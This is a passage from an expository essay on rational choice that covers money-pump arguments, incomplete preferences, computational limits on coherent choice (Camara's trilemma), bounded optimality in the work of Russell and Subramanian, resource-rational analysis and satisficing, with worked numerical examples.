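He adds a principle of precaution, under which an agent takes an option if refusing it could lead to something worse and could not lead to anything the agent prefers. The owner might accept or refuse offer 4. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave the owner with the album minus $10, and could not lead to anything they prefer to the album, so they would accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between the album and the egg minus $20, and the owner might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave them with the egg minus $20, and could not lead to anything they prefer to the egg minus $10. So they pay the $10, although they could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer.

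Gustafsson's arguments for the remaining axioms depend on completeness. Consider someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in their coffee and two, or between two and three, but prefers three to one. They are indifferent within each of the first two pairs, so their preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences. Small charges create such a cycle. The person prefers one free lump to two for a cent, two for a cent to three for two cents, and three for two cents to one free. The argument needs completeness because any charge, however small, breaks indifference but does not necessarily break a preferential gap, where someone neither prefers one of the options nor is indifferent between them.

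A money pump against agents that violate independence can use Allais's gambles. Gamble 3 pays $500,000 if any of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn, and Gamble 4 pays $2,500,000 on ten of those eleven tickets. Suppose an agent prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, but prefers a sure $500,000 to a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. The agent holds Gamble 4. If one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn, a trader will offer to swap the gamble for a sure $500,000 before revealing which ticket it was. The agent knows it would accept, which would turn its Gamble 4 into Gamble 3, so it pays the trader a small fee now not to make the offer. It could have kept Gamble 4 without paying by declining the offer later. For the continuity axiom, Gustafsson finds only an argument that is "almost" a money pump.

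### Remembering what one has turned down

AI safety researchers commonly claim that theorems show any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to needless losses. Thornley goes through the theorems they cite and finds none that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, isn't about losses. The complete class theorem does concern policies that another policy beats, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps are arguments with premises that one can deny, and Thornley denies one of them.

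He proposes that an agent with preferential gaps adopt a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The owner who swapped the egg for the album would then refuse to trade the album for the egg minus $10.

The policy also protects the owner from the four-offer pump. The owner has turned down the album by offer 4, so they can't take the album minus $10 and must keep the egg. That makes it safe to refuse offer 3. They can't accept the egg minus $20 at offer 2, because they have just turned down the egg minus $10. So refusing offer 1 leads to the egg or the album. Neither is worse than the egg minus $10, so the owner no longer has any reason to pay.

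Thornley shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up an option only if it can still reach another that is no worse, so the policy always leaves it an acceptable choice. The professor's strict preferences aren't transitive. The policy would let them keep A without paying, but only by refusing C at the end, although they prefer C to A. Also in 2023, Sami Petersen worked out a formal rule for agents with incomplete preferences, in which the agent compares whole plans and avoids any that is worse than another available plan.

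A limited agent may struggle with the other two assumptions. Suppose someone has no preference between a $50,000 job and an artist's residency, turns down the job for the residency, and the residency is unexpectedly cancelled. The only options left are the same job at $49,000 or unemployment. Both are worse than the job they turned down, so the policy as stated forbids both. An obvious fix is to suspend the policy when every remaining option is worse than one the agent rejected, but then it no longer prevents every loss.

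The policy also requires memory. An agent with complete preferences can compare the options available now and forget earlier ones, whereas Thornley's agent has to keep a list of rejected options and check each new choice against it. It can drop an option from the list when it later rejects a better one, but neither option is better when there is a preferential gap between them, so the list may keep growing.

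Gustafsson would object that the list shouldn't matter, because he assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. He calls this decision-tree separability. When the owner has the album and someone offers the egg minus $10, the egg without the $10 loss is no longer available. Refusing the offer because of that lost option looks like finishing a bad film because one has paid for the ticket. Gustafsson also spends a chapter arguing against resolute choice, the view that an agent should stick to its earlier plan.

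Separability is very plausible when the agent prefers one of the remaining options, since the past then seems a poor reason to take the worse one. It is less plausible when there is a gap between the options, as there is for the owner between the album and the egg minus $10. Something other than preference must then settle the choice, and a rule that prevents a needless loss seems at least as good as a coin toss. Gustafsson may be right that nothing *requires* the owner to follow such a rule. But if the owner is permitted to follow it, anyone who can remember what they have turned down can avoid the loss, even with incomplete preferences.

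*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on work by Thornley and Petersen to argue that rationality does not require an agent's preferences to be coherent across every situation.

### Are exploiters common enough to matter?

The philosopher Adam Bales (not the R. Eugene Bales who separated standards from decision procedures) raised a different objection in 2023. Becoming unexploitable can itself use up resources, so an agent may do better to remain exploitable if exploiters are rare. Suppose the professor has a one in a thousand chance of ever meeting such a dean, and would lose $60 before catching on. The expected loss is 6 cents, and an afternoon spent making all their preferences about jobs consistent would be worth far more than that to the professor if spent on something else.

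Gustafsson anticipates this objection and thinks it misses the point. He assumes that if a combination of preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation. Whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whether they happen to meet a crooked dean. He says he is not trying to show that avoiding cycles is useful, or that cycles are likely to do harm.

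The two positions are compatible, because Gustafsson evaluates preferences, while Bales asks whether an agent should spend resources changing them. A lock that can be picked in ten seconds is a bad lock even in a village without burglars, but the villagers needn't replace it. Someone who recommends the axioms to limited agents because violations cost money has to answer Bales's question, and the answer depends on how often the losses occur and the resources needed to prevent them.

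An incoherent agent can lose out even when nobody is exploiting it. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen by 73% of people. Together these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so each outcome is $10 better.

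These people were bracketing their choices, which means deciding parts of a problem separately. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) reports experiments in which 68–78% of subjects fitted a model of narrow bracketing, where each decision ignores the others, and only 6–13% considered the decisions together. Tversky and Kahneman's problem is small enough to solve by hand, so lack of computing power doesn't excuse the answer, though it might in a problem with hundreds of decisions.

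### What coherence requires when decisions interact

Gustafsson considers whether completeness is too demanding for limited minds. He replies that an agent need not store a ranking of every pair of options, just as a calculator doesn't store every sum but uses a small procedure to work each one out on demand. This is a good reply for comparisons between two options, but it doesn't show that an agent can find the best of 2^300 combinations, even if it can quickly compare any two of them.

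In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara models a limited agent who makes *n* decisions, each of which adds one component to the outcome. A shopper's outcome is a list of how much they get of each product, and an investor's is a list of the income from each asset. The components may depend on chance, including the same chance events. The agent can make each decision freely, without a shared budget.

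Camara calls a pattern of choices *rational* if it maximises the expected value of the same continuous utility function on every menu of options. The function need not represent what the person really wants. A pattern is *tractable* if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can produce it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description. Doubling the number of two-way decisions roughly doubles the length of the description but squares the number of combinations.

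This limit is very lenient, since it allows procedures far too slow for any person to use. It applies to the whole pattern of choices rather than to any one menu, because a program can always store the answer to a single problem.

Interaction between choices makes the task hard. Suppose someone can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, and doesn't care which kind. A coin will be tossed once, and they choose which side gets them an apple and, separately, which side gets them a pear. Choosing different sides guarantees them fruit, which is worth 1, while choosing the same side for both gets them fruit only half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average. A narrow bracketer, who considers each choice separately, sees no difference because each fruit has an even chance of arriving whichever side they choose.

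With more fruits and more possible events, this becomes a famously hard puzzle. For example, a host might have three wishes: (1) Ann or Bob comes, (2) Ann stays away or Bob comes, and (3) at least one of them stays away. Each wish corresponds to one of three equally likely events. "Ann comes" represents an apple that arrives in event 1, and "Ann stays away" represents an apple that arrives in events 2 and 3. "Bob comes" represents a pear that arrives in events 1 and 2, and "Bob stays away" represents a pear that arrives in event 3. The chance of getting any fruit then equals the share of wishes fulfilled. Inviting only Bob fulfils all three, and every other combination fulfils two.

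With hundreds of guests, anyone who could always find the best fruit order could also solve every puzzle of this kind, known as MAX 2-SAT. No polynomial-time method can do that unless P equals NP. Camara proves that a similar translation exists for every utility function that treats the decisions alike and isn't a sum of separate terms.

The resulting theorem says that if P and NP differ, choices that are rational, tractable and symmetric (unaffected by swapping the decisions around) must maximise a utility function of the form

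u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

An agent that maximises a sum like this can make each decision separately, so it behaves just as a narrow bracketer would. An investor who cares only about total income can therefore be both coherent and tractable only if they are indifferent to risk, because risk aversion makes the value of one asset depend on the others.

Without symmetry, some interaction between decisions is possible. In Camara's example, a consumer's needs for sunscreen and for a winter coat both depend on where they live. They can work out what they would buy in each place, and then choose the place. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing, and proves that rational and tractable choices always amount to some form of it. He states the limit on interaction using a graph with a point for each decision and a line between any two that interact. However one simplifies the graph by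 deleting points and merging neighbours, the largest group of points that are all joined to one another must grow no faster than the logarithm of *n*.

### A better result from breaking the axioms

Camara then asks how well an agent does by its real goal if it insists on coherence. Suppose the goal is the square root of total winnings, so each extra euro matters less to the agent than the last. A lottery has 100 tickets, one of which will win, and the agent makes 98 decisions. In decision *n*, it can bet either on ticket *n* or on tickets 99 and 100 together. Each successful bet pays €1.

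Each decision is easy when viewed separately, because two tickets are better than one. An agent that brackets narrowly therefore bets on tickets 99 and 100 all 98 times. It has a 2% chance of winning €98, so its expected value is 0.02 × √98 ≈ 0.20.

Another agent uses what computer scientists call a greedy method. It makes the decisions in order, taking into account the bets it has already made but ignoring those still to come. It also begins by betting on tickets 99 and 100, for a value of 0.02. At the next decision, betting on the same tickets again would raise the value to 0.02 × √2 ≈ 0.028, but betting on ticket 2 would raise it to 0.03. So it bets on ticket 2, and it spreads all its later bets for the same reason. It ends up with a 99% chance of winning €1, for a value of 0.99. This is the best possible result here and about five times the bracketer's value.

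Anyone who saw this particular lottery could work out the answer. Camara's theorem concerns methods that have to cope with every menu. For a large class of goals, including the square root of the total, it establishes two things:

- For any rational and tractable method, there are menus on which it gets a vanishing fraction of the best possible value as the number of decisions grows.
- The greedy method is tractable and always gets at least half the best possible value, but it breaks the axioms.

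Camara calls this the choice trilemma, because for such goals an agent can be any two of rational, tractable and close to optimal, but not all three. For any rational and tractable method, there is also a tractable one that never does worse and sometimes does better. This new method runs both the rational method and the greedy one, and takes whichever answer has the higher expected value.

The theorems rest on three unproved assumptions of increasing strength. 3-SAT, the puzzle in the table, is the problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list, each with three alternatives, can hold at once.

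| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Narrow bracketing | P ≠ NP: no program solves every 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time. |
| Choice trilemma | No program does so even with a crib sheet of polynomial length for each size of puzzle. |
| Dynamic bracketing | Even with such a crib sheet, the time needed grows exponentially. |

One can object that we learn little about ordinary menus from a theorem about the hardest ones. Camara replies in *Tractable Choice* (2023) with the example of a procedure that finds the best answer within a minute in 99% of cases and settles for something worse in the rest. The procedure may be reasonable, but the axioms require the best answer every time, so anyone who approves of it has already given up the standard definition of rationality. This is a fair reply to someone who insists on full coherence, but it doesn't show how much real shoppers or investors would lose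 by being coherent, which depends on the menus they face.

The greedy method breaks continuity, the axiom for which Gustafsson has no full money pump, because decisions early in its order take absolute priority over later ones. The combined method departs further from the theory, since the utility function it appears to maximise changes with the menu. Camara's results show that an agent can lose more by avoiding exploitation than it would lose to an exploiter. In the lottery, the bracketer has coherent preferences and can't be money-pumped, but it gets 0.20. The greedy agent gets 0.99, and could lose three-quarters of that to an exploiter and still be ahead. The results don't show that these heuristics are safe from exploitation, because Camara compares what methods earn from single menus and doesn't consider traders who offer one deal after another.

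Gustafsson's arguments start from the premise that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could keep for free, and none of these objections refutes it. A limited agent can obey it whenever it can see the whole series of offers and what each would leave it with. But if preventing exploitation takes resources, the arguments can't establish that such an agent should make all its preferences coherent in case somebody exploits them. The agent has reason to protect itself only if the resources this takes are worth no more than the loss it expects to prevent. Some protection takes very little effort. For example, a professor who writes "started with A" on a slip of paper can refuse to buy A back, and so loses at most $40.

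## Can the maximising standard be applied to programs instead of single acts?

The professor's slip of paper leaves their preferences incoherent, but it improves how they decide by enough to outweigh its drawbacks. One could judge every part of an agent's decision procedure this way. This would keep the aim of maximising expected utility but apply it to how the agent decides instead of to each act.

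According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herbert Simon and the statistician I. J. Good were among the first to draw attention to the effort that maximising takes. Good observed in 1952 that following the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, which real agents have an interest in limiting. Both men kept expected utility as the standard in their early work. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), trace the next step to 1971, when Good distinguished two types of rationality. Type I, the ordinary kind, ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. Type II maximises expected utility after taking them into account.

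### What a piece of reasoning is worth

Suppose an agent has to choose between A, which is worth 10, and B, which is worth 30 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. B's expected value is 9, so an agent that decides at once takes A. If the agent could first calculate what B is worth, it would take B in the 30% of cases where B is worth 30, and A in the rest, for an expected result of 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16. This is 6 more than it gets by taking A at once, so the calculation is worth doing if it uses resources worth less than 6. The value of computation is this expected gain minus the value of the resources used.

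The whole gain comes from the chance that the agent will change its choice. If A were worth 30 or more, nothing the agent could learn about B would give it a reason to switch, so the calculation would waste time.

A rough calculation can leave an agent better off than an exact one. Suppose a quick check gives the right verdict on B 80% of the time, whether B is good or bad. The agent takes B if the verdict is favourable and A if it isn't. It gets 30 with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and 10 with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62, for an expected result of 13.4. If doing the check reduces the result by 1 and doing the full calculation reduces it by 5, the agent can expect 12.4 with the check and 11 with the full calculation.

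Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes it as Bayesian lore that a decision-maker should never turn down free information, because at worst it leaves them where they were. On this view, any apparent exception involves information that was not really free. The lore assumes that the agent makes good use of what it learns, but the regression models that performed worse than the take-the-best heuristic did not use their information well.

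The harm a delay does depends on the situation. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz worked through the case of an automated system in an intensive-care unit. The system must decide whether to start a costly treatment for a patient who is gasping for breath, and to do so it needs to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain condition. It can run a simulation that becomes more precise the longer it runs, or use a simplified medical model that improves faster at first but more slowly later.

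Horvitz separated the value of a better answer from the cost of waiting for it, and drew curves for each. Here are some invented numbers with the same general pattern:

| | After 1 minute | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the simulation's answer | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Value of the simplified model's answer | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| Share of that value left, stable patient | 100% | 90% | 80% |
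| Share of that value left, emergency | 90% | 40% | 10% |

For a stable patient, the best plan is to run the simulation for ten minutes, which is worth 80 × 0.8 = 64. In an emergency, the best plan is to use the simplified model for one minute, which is worth 40 × 0.9 = 36, while the simulation is worth at most 60 × 0.4 = 24. Horvitz added that under severe time pressure, a stored rule may be better than anything the system could compute. He used the term "bounded optimality" for choosing the available strategy with the highest net value.

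### From deliberations to programs

Choosing how to reason also takes reasoning, and that choice can be harder than the original one. Suppose A is still worth 10, but B is now worth 30 only if two independent conditions both hold, each with probability 0.3. Checking only one of them is pointless, because even if that condition holds, B's expected value rises only to 0.3 × 30 = 9, and the agent still takes A.

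Checking both is worthwhile, though. The agent gets 30 with probability 0.09 and 10 otherwise, for an expected result of 11.8. If each check subtracts 1 from the result and the agent stops when the first one fails, checking subtracts 1.3 on average, which is less than the gain of 1.8. An agent that evaluated one step at a time would never begin. To avoid this mistake in general, it would have to compare whole sequences of steps, which also takes effort. Horvitz accepted that designers have to cap this higher-level effort, using experience or a rule of thumb, to avoid an infinite regress.

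Russell and Subramanian concluded that the maximising test should apply to something other than acts or deliberations. They distinguished four notions of rationality:

- Perfect rationality: at every moment, the agent acts so as to maximise its expected utility, given what it has observed.
- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually arrives at the act that was best when it started thinking.
- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent carries out the best combination of reasoning and action.
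- Bounded optimality: the agent's program does at least as well as any other program that its machine could run.

Perfect rationality is another name for the ideal standard. Real programs can achieve calculative rationality, but it is often useless. A calculatively rational chess program would find the right move, but might take 10^50 times too long.

Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality as metalevel rationality, though they allow that Good and Simon may have meant something closer to bounded optimality. In chess with a time limit for each move, a metalevel rational program would examine whichever positions led it to the best move in time. In many cases a very short search would be enough if it covered the right positions. But finding those positions also takes computation, which the standard doesn't count, so real programs generally can't meet it.

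Both acts and deliberations come from programs, and programs are what a designer controls. Russell and Subramanian argue that only a standard for programs avoids making demands that no program can meet. Let M be a machine, l a program it can run and E an environment. V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in E. If there are several possible environments, V is their average, weighted by probability:

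V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

A program is bounded optimal for M in **E** if no other program that M can run has a higher V.

The definition counts the time a program takes as part of its performance. A chess program that searched every line to the end would lose on the clock, however good its eventual move. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 programs. Most of them can't play chess, but at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes the standard as "attainable by its very definition".

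### Sorting the mail

To show that people can build bounded-optimal programs, Russell and Subramanian studied a simplified machine that reads postcodes and sends letters to the right bins. It has a set of reading procedures, and the slower ones are more accurate. If the next letter arrives before the machine has dealt with the current one, the machine jams, so it has to act on its best answer before then.

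If the next letter will arrive at a known time, the best program is the most accurate procedure that finishes before then. If each second of delay carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the procedure with the highest accuracy minus its total penalty. But if the arrival time is uncertain, the best program may be a sequence of procedures.

Suppose a quick procedure takes one second and is right 50% of the time, while a slow one takes five seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds. The quick procedure has a 90% chance of finishing before it arrives, so it sorts 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of letters correctly. The slow one has a 50% chance of finishing, so it also sorts 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% correctly. If the machine runs the quick one first and then the slow one, there is a 50% chance that only the quick one finishes and a 40%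 chance that both do. The machine then sorts 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 61% correctly.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter with 40 neural networks, whose running times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that accuracy rises steeply with time, from 59% after one second to 93% after three. The sorter could also reject a letter immediately. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better without any extra hardware, though this figure depends on the assumed accuracy curve. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

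Finding the best sequence was easy in this case. Running a worse procedure after a better one is pointless, which leaves about 2^40 sequences (roughly a trillion). But Russell and Subramanian's method builds the best sequence from shorter ones and takes on the order of 40² × 820 ≈ 1.3 million steps, where 820 is the total running time of the networks in seconds.

### Allowing for a faster machine

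The best program for one machine may not be the best for a slightly faster one, which makes strict bounded optimality hard to prove anything general about. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has it if there is some constant k such that l, on a machine k times as fast, does at least as well as every rival l′ on the original machine. In the worst-case version, the condition is

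V\*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, **E**)

where V\* is the lowest value that a program gets in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the faster machine. The same k has to work for every rival and for every n above some threshold. If k is 2, the program is basically sound and needs a chip that is twice as fast. If k is a billion, the property is of little practical use.

This slack allows one program to handle every pattern of deadlines. The program runs a procedure suited to a one-second deadline, then one suited to two seconds, then four, eight and so on. If the deadline turns out to be five seconds, running the procedures up to and including the eight-second one takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds on the original machine. A machine four times as fast does this in 3.75 seconds, so it has an answer at least as good as any that the original machine could have produced in five. The same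 holds for any other deadline, because the steps never add up to more than four times the time allowed.

### Human minds and the cost of changing one's mind

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. According to Lieder and Griffiths, earlier researchers had proposed so many heuristics that it was often hard to predict which one a person would use in a new situation. They propose working out which mental procedure would make the best use of a person's limited time and mental capacity, and then comparing it with what people do. In a simple form, the resource-rational procedure m is the one, among those the person's brain can carry out, that maximises

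E[u(result of m)] − E[cost of m]

where E stands for the expected value, u is the utility of the result, and the cost includes time and mental effort.

The tree-spotter who recalls a single example is right 58% of the time. If they instead recalled up to three examples, stopping as soon as two agreed, they would recall 2.42 examples on average and be right 61.4% of the time. Suppose a correct answer is worth €1 and the effort of recalling each example is equivalent to losing 3 cents. Recalling one example is then the better method, because it yields an average of 58 − 3 = 55 cents, while the longer method yields 61.4 − 7.3 = 54.1 cents. At 1 cent per example, the longer method is better, yielding 58.9 cents compared with 57.

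Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, measure the cost of deliberation by how much it changes the agent's choice probabilities. Before deliberating, the agent would choose each option x with probability Q(x), and afterwards with probability P(x). The best P maximises

Σ P(x) × U(x) − (1/α) × Σ P(x) × log[P(x) / Q(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is zero if P and Q are the same and grows as they become more different. The number α determines how much the agent can deliberate. In the solution, P(x) is proportional to Q(x) × e^(αU(x)).

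Suppose an agent has two options, worth 0 and 1, and starts out equally likely to choose either. If α is 0, the agent can't deliberate at all and picks the better option half the time. If α is 1, it picks the better option 73% of the time, and if α is 3, 95% of the time. The ideal agent has an unlimited α. A bounded agent should sometimes choose the worse option, because always choosing the better one would take more deliberation than the gain justifies.

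Ortega and colleagues compare such an agent to someone looking for a long straw in a huge, disordered pile. There are too many straws to measure, so it makes sense to draw them at random until one is long enough. The search time depends on the proportion of straws that are long enough, not on the size of the pile. The theory's weakness is that it assumes one number can represent all of an agent's limits. An agent short of memory may need a different method from one short of time.

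### Which limits, and which environments?

A bounded-optimal program is optimal only for a particular machine, so someone has to decide which of an agent's limits count as part of the machine. Suppose a clerk without a pen adds up a long bill by rounding each item. If the lack of a pen is a fixed limit, rounding may be the best available method. But if there was a pen in the next room, the clerk should have fetched it. If we treat all of an agent's present habits as fixed, it has only one program available, and that program is automatically optimal. If we treat too little as fixed, we could blame a person for not having the memory of a data centre.

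Lieder and Griffiths treat a person's cognitive limits as fixed in their analysis, but accept that it may need redoing if those limits change a lot, for instance through exhaustion. Thorstad's proposal to hold the mind's architecture fixed would serve a similar purpose. Another answer is that the limits to hold fixed depend on what the person asking can change. A programmer with an eight-megabyte computer wants the best program for that computer, while someone with money to spend may want to know which computer to buy, and their answers don't conflict. This works well for advice, but anyone criticising an agent's program still faces Carr's question of which limits excuse it.

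The choice of environments matters just as much. The limited agent's machine can run a program that enters 481205 without computing anything. If the environment consists only of the safe with that code, this program is bounded optimal, since it makes €999. By this standard, the agent should then make the lucky guess that seemed so odd as a model of rational behaviour.

The result changes if the program has to deal with many safes, each with a code from a different place in pi, and the machine can neither compute nor store those codes. Any guess then loses €0.999 on average, so the best program doesn't guess. Russell and Subramanian note that type II rationality and bounded optimality coincide for an agent designed to make a single decision in a single situation. Bounded optimality therefore improves on type II rationality only when a range of situations is considered, and it doesn't specify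 which range.

Two reasonable assumptions about when letters arrive can lead to opposite recommendations. When the next letter could arrive at any time within ten seconds, the mail sorter did best by running the quick procedure and then the slow one. If letters arrive exactly every 5.5 seconds, that sequence never finishes and is right only 50% of the time, while the slow procedure alone is right 90% of the time. The program with doubling deadlines would handle both arrival patterns, but it needs a faster machine and protects only against uncertainty about timing.

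A designer who doesn't know where a program will run can include more environments and give each a probability, but the program is then only as good as those probabilities. One could instead use the actual frequency of each situation, but then a well-designed program may fail the test because of events nobody had reason to expect.

It is also unclear whether to judge people's habits by the environment they are in now or the one that shaped those habits. Lieder and Griffiths report that researchers have explained several apparent biases, including the gambler's fallacy, by how laboratory tasks and goals differ from those of everyday life. This may explain why people have the habit, but it doesn't make the habit a good one to use in a casino.

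### Can anyone find the best program?

The definition of bounded optimality guarantees that the machine can run the best program, in the same way that the limited agent can enter 481205. It doesn't guarantee that the agent or a designer can find that program, so bounded optimality may not satisfy "ought implies can". Russell and Subramanian built only very simple agents and thought that strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve with a larger choice of programs.

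A follower of Bales could reply that a standard of correctness for programs doesn't have to help anyone find correct programs. This is consistent, but defenders of the ideal standard can say the same about acts. Bounded optimality still has the advantage that at least one program for the machine meets it.

A more practical reply is that a designer can search for a program once and use it many times. If a better program saves one cent per letter, a post office that sorts a million letters saves €10,000, which could pay for a lot of searching. An agent that works out from scratch how to think about each letter can't spread the cost over many letters. The designer also doesn't need the best program, since the first few improvements may produce most of the gain.

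Russell and Subramanian show how a designer could get close to the bounded-optimal program by learning from experience. Suppose a learning method finds reading procedures whose accuracy is within 0.02 of the best possible for their running times, and estimates their accuracy to within 0.01. The program built from them then falls short of the optimum by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the sequence they choose and underrate a better one. In general, the two errors stay this small only with high probability. The theorem applies to short independent tasks whose pattern doesn't change, such as sorting letters, and the learning happens before the agent starts work.

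### Is every behaviour optimal at some cost?

Someone who always buys the first car they see is acting optimally if looking at a second car carries a large enough penalty. One can defend any behaviour this way, by assigning no penalty to what the agent did and an enormous penalty to everything else. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that behaviour is optimal only relative to some objective, and that for any policy one can construct an objective that makes it the best.

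So finding *some* cost that makes a behaviour optimal is no evidence that the behaviour is rational. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the costs separately and then predicting what people will do in new conditions. Suppose separate tests show that recalling an example costs the tree-spotter 3 cents' worth of effort. If the prize for a correct answer doubles to €2, recalling one example leaves 116 − 3 = 113 cents and the longer method leaves 122.7 − 7.3 = 115.4 cents. A resource-rational tree-spotter should therefore switch to the longer method. If they don't, the explanation fails, even if a higher cost chosen afterwards would fit their behaviour.

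Lieder and Griffiths want to base the limits in their models on measurements of the mind's elementary operations, which leaves less room for inventing limits. Expected-utility theory needs a similar constraint, because inventing a suitable utility function can also make almost any choice look rational.

The problem is worse if researchers infer the cost from the behaviour. In one of the models that Ortega and colleagues describe, an agent tries to maximise its utility but runs out of resources and settles for whatever it has found. To an outside observer, the agent seems to have weighed utility against the cost of deliberation. This model avoids the regress because the agent never thinks about its own costs. But an observer could describe a badly organised search in the same terms, so the description alone doesn't show that the agent used its resources well.

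### Expected utility as the measure of programs

The standard still uses expected utility when it is applied to programs instead of acts. V is the expected utility of running a program, and bounded optimality requires the designer to maximise it. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as part of the designer's problem, so the agent need not represent it. A program made entirely of rules of thumb can be bounded optimal. So can one whose choices violate the axioms, if the alternatives that satisfy them perform worse, as they did in Camara's lottery.

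People who reject expected utility for reasons unrelated to computing power can therefore raise the same objection to using it to choose programs. If one investment program pays out like Allais's Gamble 1 and another like Gamble 2, the designer still has to decide whether to choose between them by expected utility.

Russell and Subramanian also define a worst-case version of asymptotic bounded optimality, which compares programs by their lowest value, rather than their average, in environments of a given complexity. Suppose one program scores 60 in each of two equally likely environments, while another scores 100 in one and 30 in the other. The second has the higher average, at 65, but the first has the better worst case. The average is the natural choice for a mail sorter, because its total over a million letters will almost certainly be close to a million times the average. That reason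 doesn't apply to a program that makes one irreversible decision.

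## Can a rational procedure produce an irrational act?

A mail-sorting machine running the best program its hardware allows still puts some letters in the wrong bins. Bounded optimality is a standard for the program, so it leaves open how to judge each of these errors. This hardly matters for a machine, but people get advice about particular acts, and blame or compensation for them, so it matters whether a rational procedure makes the resulting act rational too.

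### Good searches with bad results

In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) imagines someone booking a hotel room for a conference. She wants to pay less than $150 and stay within five miles of the venue, in a hotel with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions. Taking the first option found that meets a preset standard is called satisficing. Herbert Simon proposed it in the 1950s as a realistic alternative to comparing every option.

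Satisficing can be the best way to search even by the maximising standard. Suppose that rooms are worth between 0 and 100 points to the traveller, all values equally likely, and that inspecting one takes 2 points' worth of effort. If she takes the first room worth at least 80, she inspects five rooms on average and gets one worth 90 on average, for a net result of 90 − 10 = 80. No other threshold does better. If she already has a room worth 80, one more inspection has a 20% chance of finding a better one, by 10 points on average, so the expected gain is 2 points, equal to the effort. Inspecting fifty rooms to find the best of them would take 100 points of effort, as much as the best possible room is worth.

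The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that setting a good threshold may be as hard as finding the best option. In this example a rough guess is enough, since a threshold of 70 yields 78.3 points and a threshold of 90 yields 75. Taking the first room regardless of its quality yields only 48.

In this simplified search, the traveller may leave better rooms unseen, but she never turns down a room that is better than the one she books. If she uses a checklist, she might turn down a better room. She could reject a $100 room with an excellent rewards programme because it is six miles away, and then book a barely acceptable one for $149. Her checklist leaves out rewards programmes, treats $149 and $1 alike, and doesn't let a low price make up for an extra mile. She would probably change her mind if she saw the two rooms side by side. But the checklist may have been her best method,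 because weighing everything about every room would take much longer.

The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational." Thorstad calls this the problem of rational irrationality, and he wants to avoid Knight's paradoxical wording.

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many intelligent people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. They seem to replace "$1.00 more than the ball" with the simpler "$1.00".

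The other example is a mother who is short of money. She is busy working out how to pay for food, her children's education and electricity, so she gives little thought to the long-term consequences of a loan. She borrows too much, can't repay it, and her family loses its home. Thorstad draws on researchers' argument that poor people can have good reason to spend their limited attention on urgent problems, and that they borrow too much as a result.

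### Can an act inherit its rationality?

Simon (1976), in *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality*, called behaviour procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". If rational behaviour requires nothing more, the traveller's booking was rational because her search was, and a rational procedure can never produce an irrational act. Thorstad calls this answer indirection. Simon may not have wanted to go that far. In a 1978 passage that Thorstad quotes in *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, he wrote that a theory must account for both how appropriate people's actions are and how effective their procedures are.

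The indirect view has an awkward implication for the bat-and-ball problem. Suppose that a person's quick answers to everyday problems are right 95 times out of 100, that each error loses them 20 cents, and that checking an answer takes 2 cents' worth of effort. Checking all 100 answers would take $2 worth of effort and prevent $1 in losses, so it is better not to check. If this person wrongly answers "10 cents", the answer comes from a rational policy, so it is rational on the indirect view. But people who see the sum worked out withdraw their answer rather than defend it by pointing to their policy.

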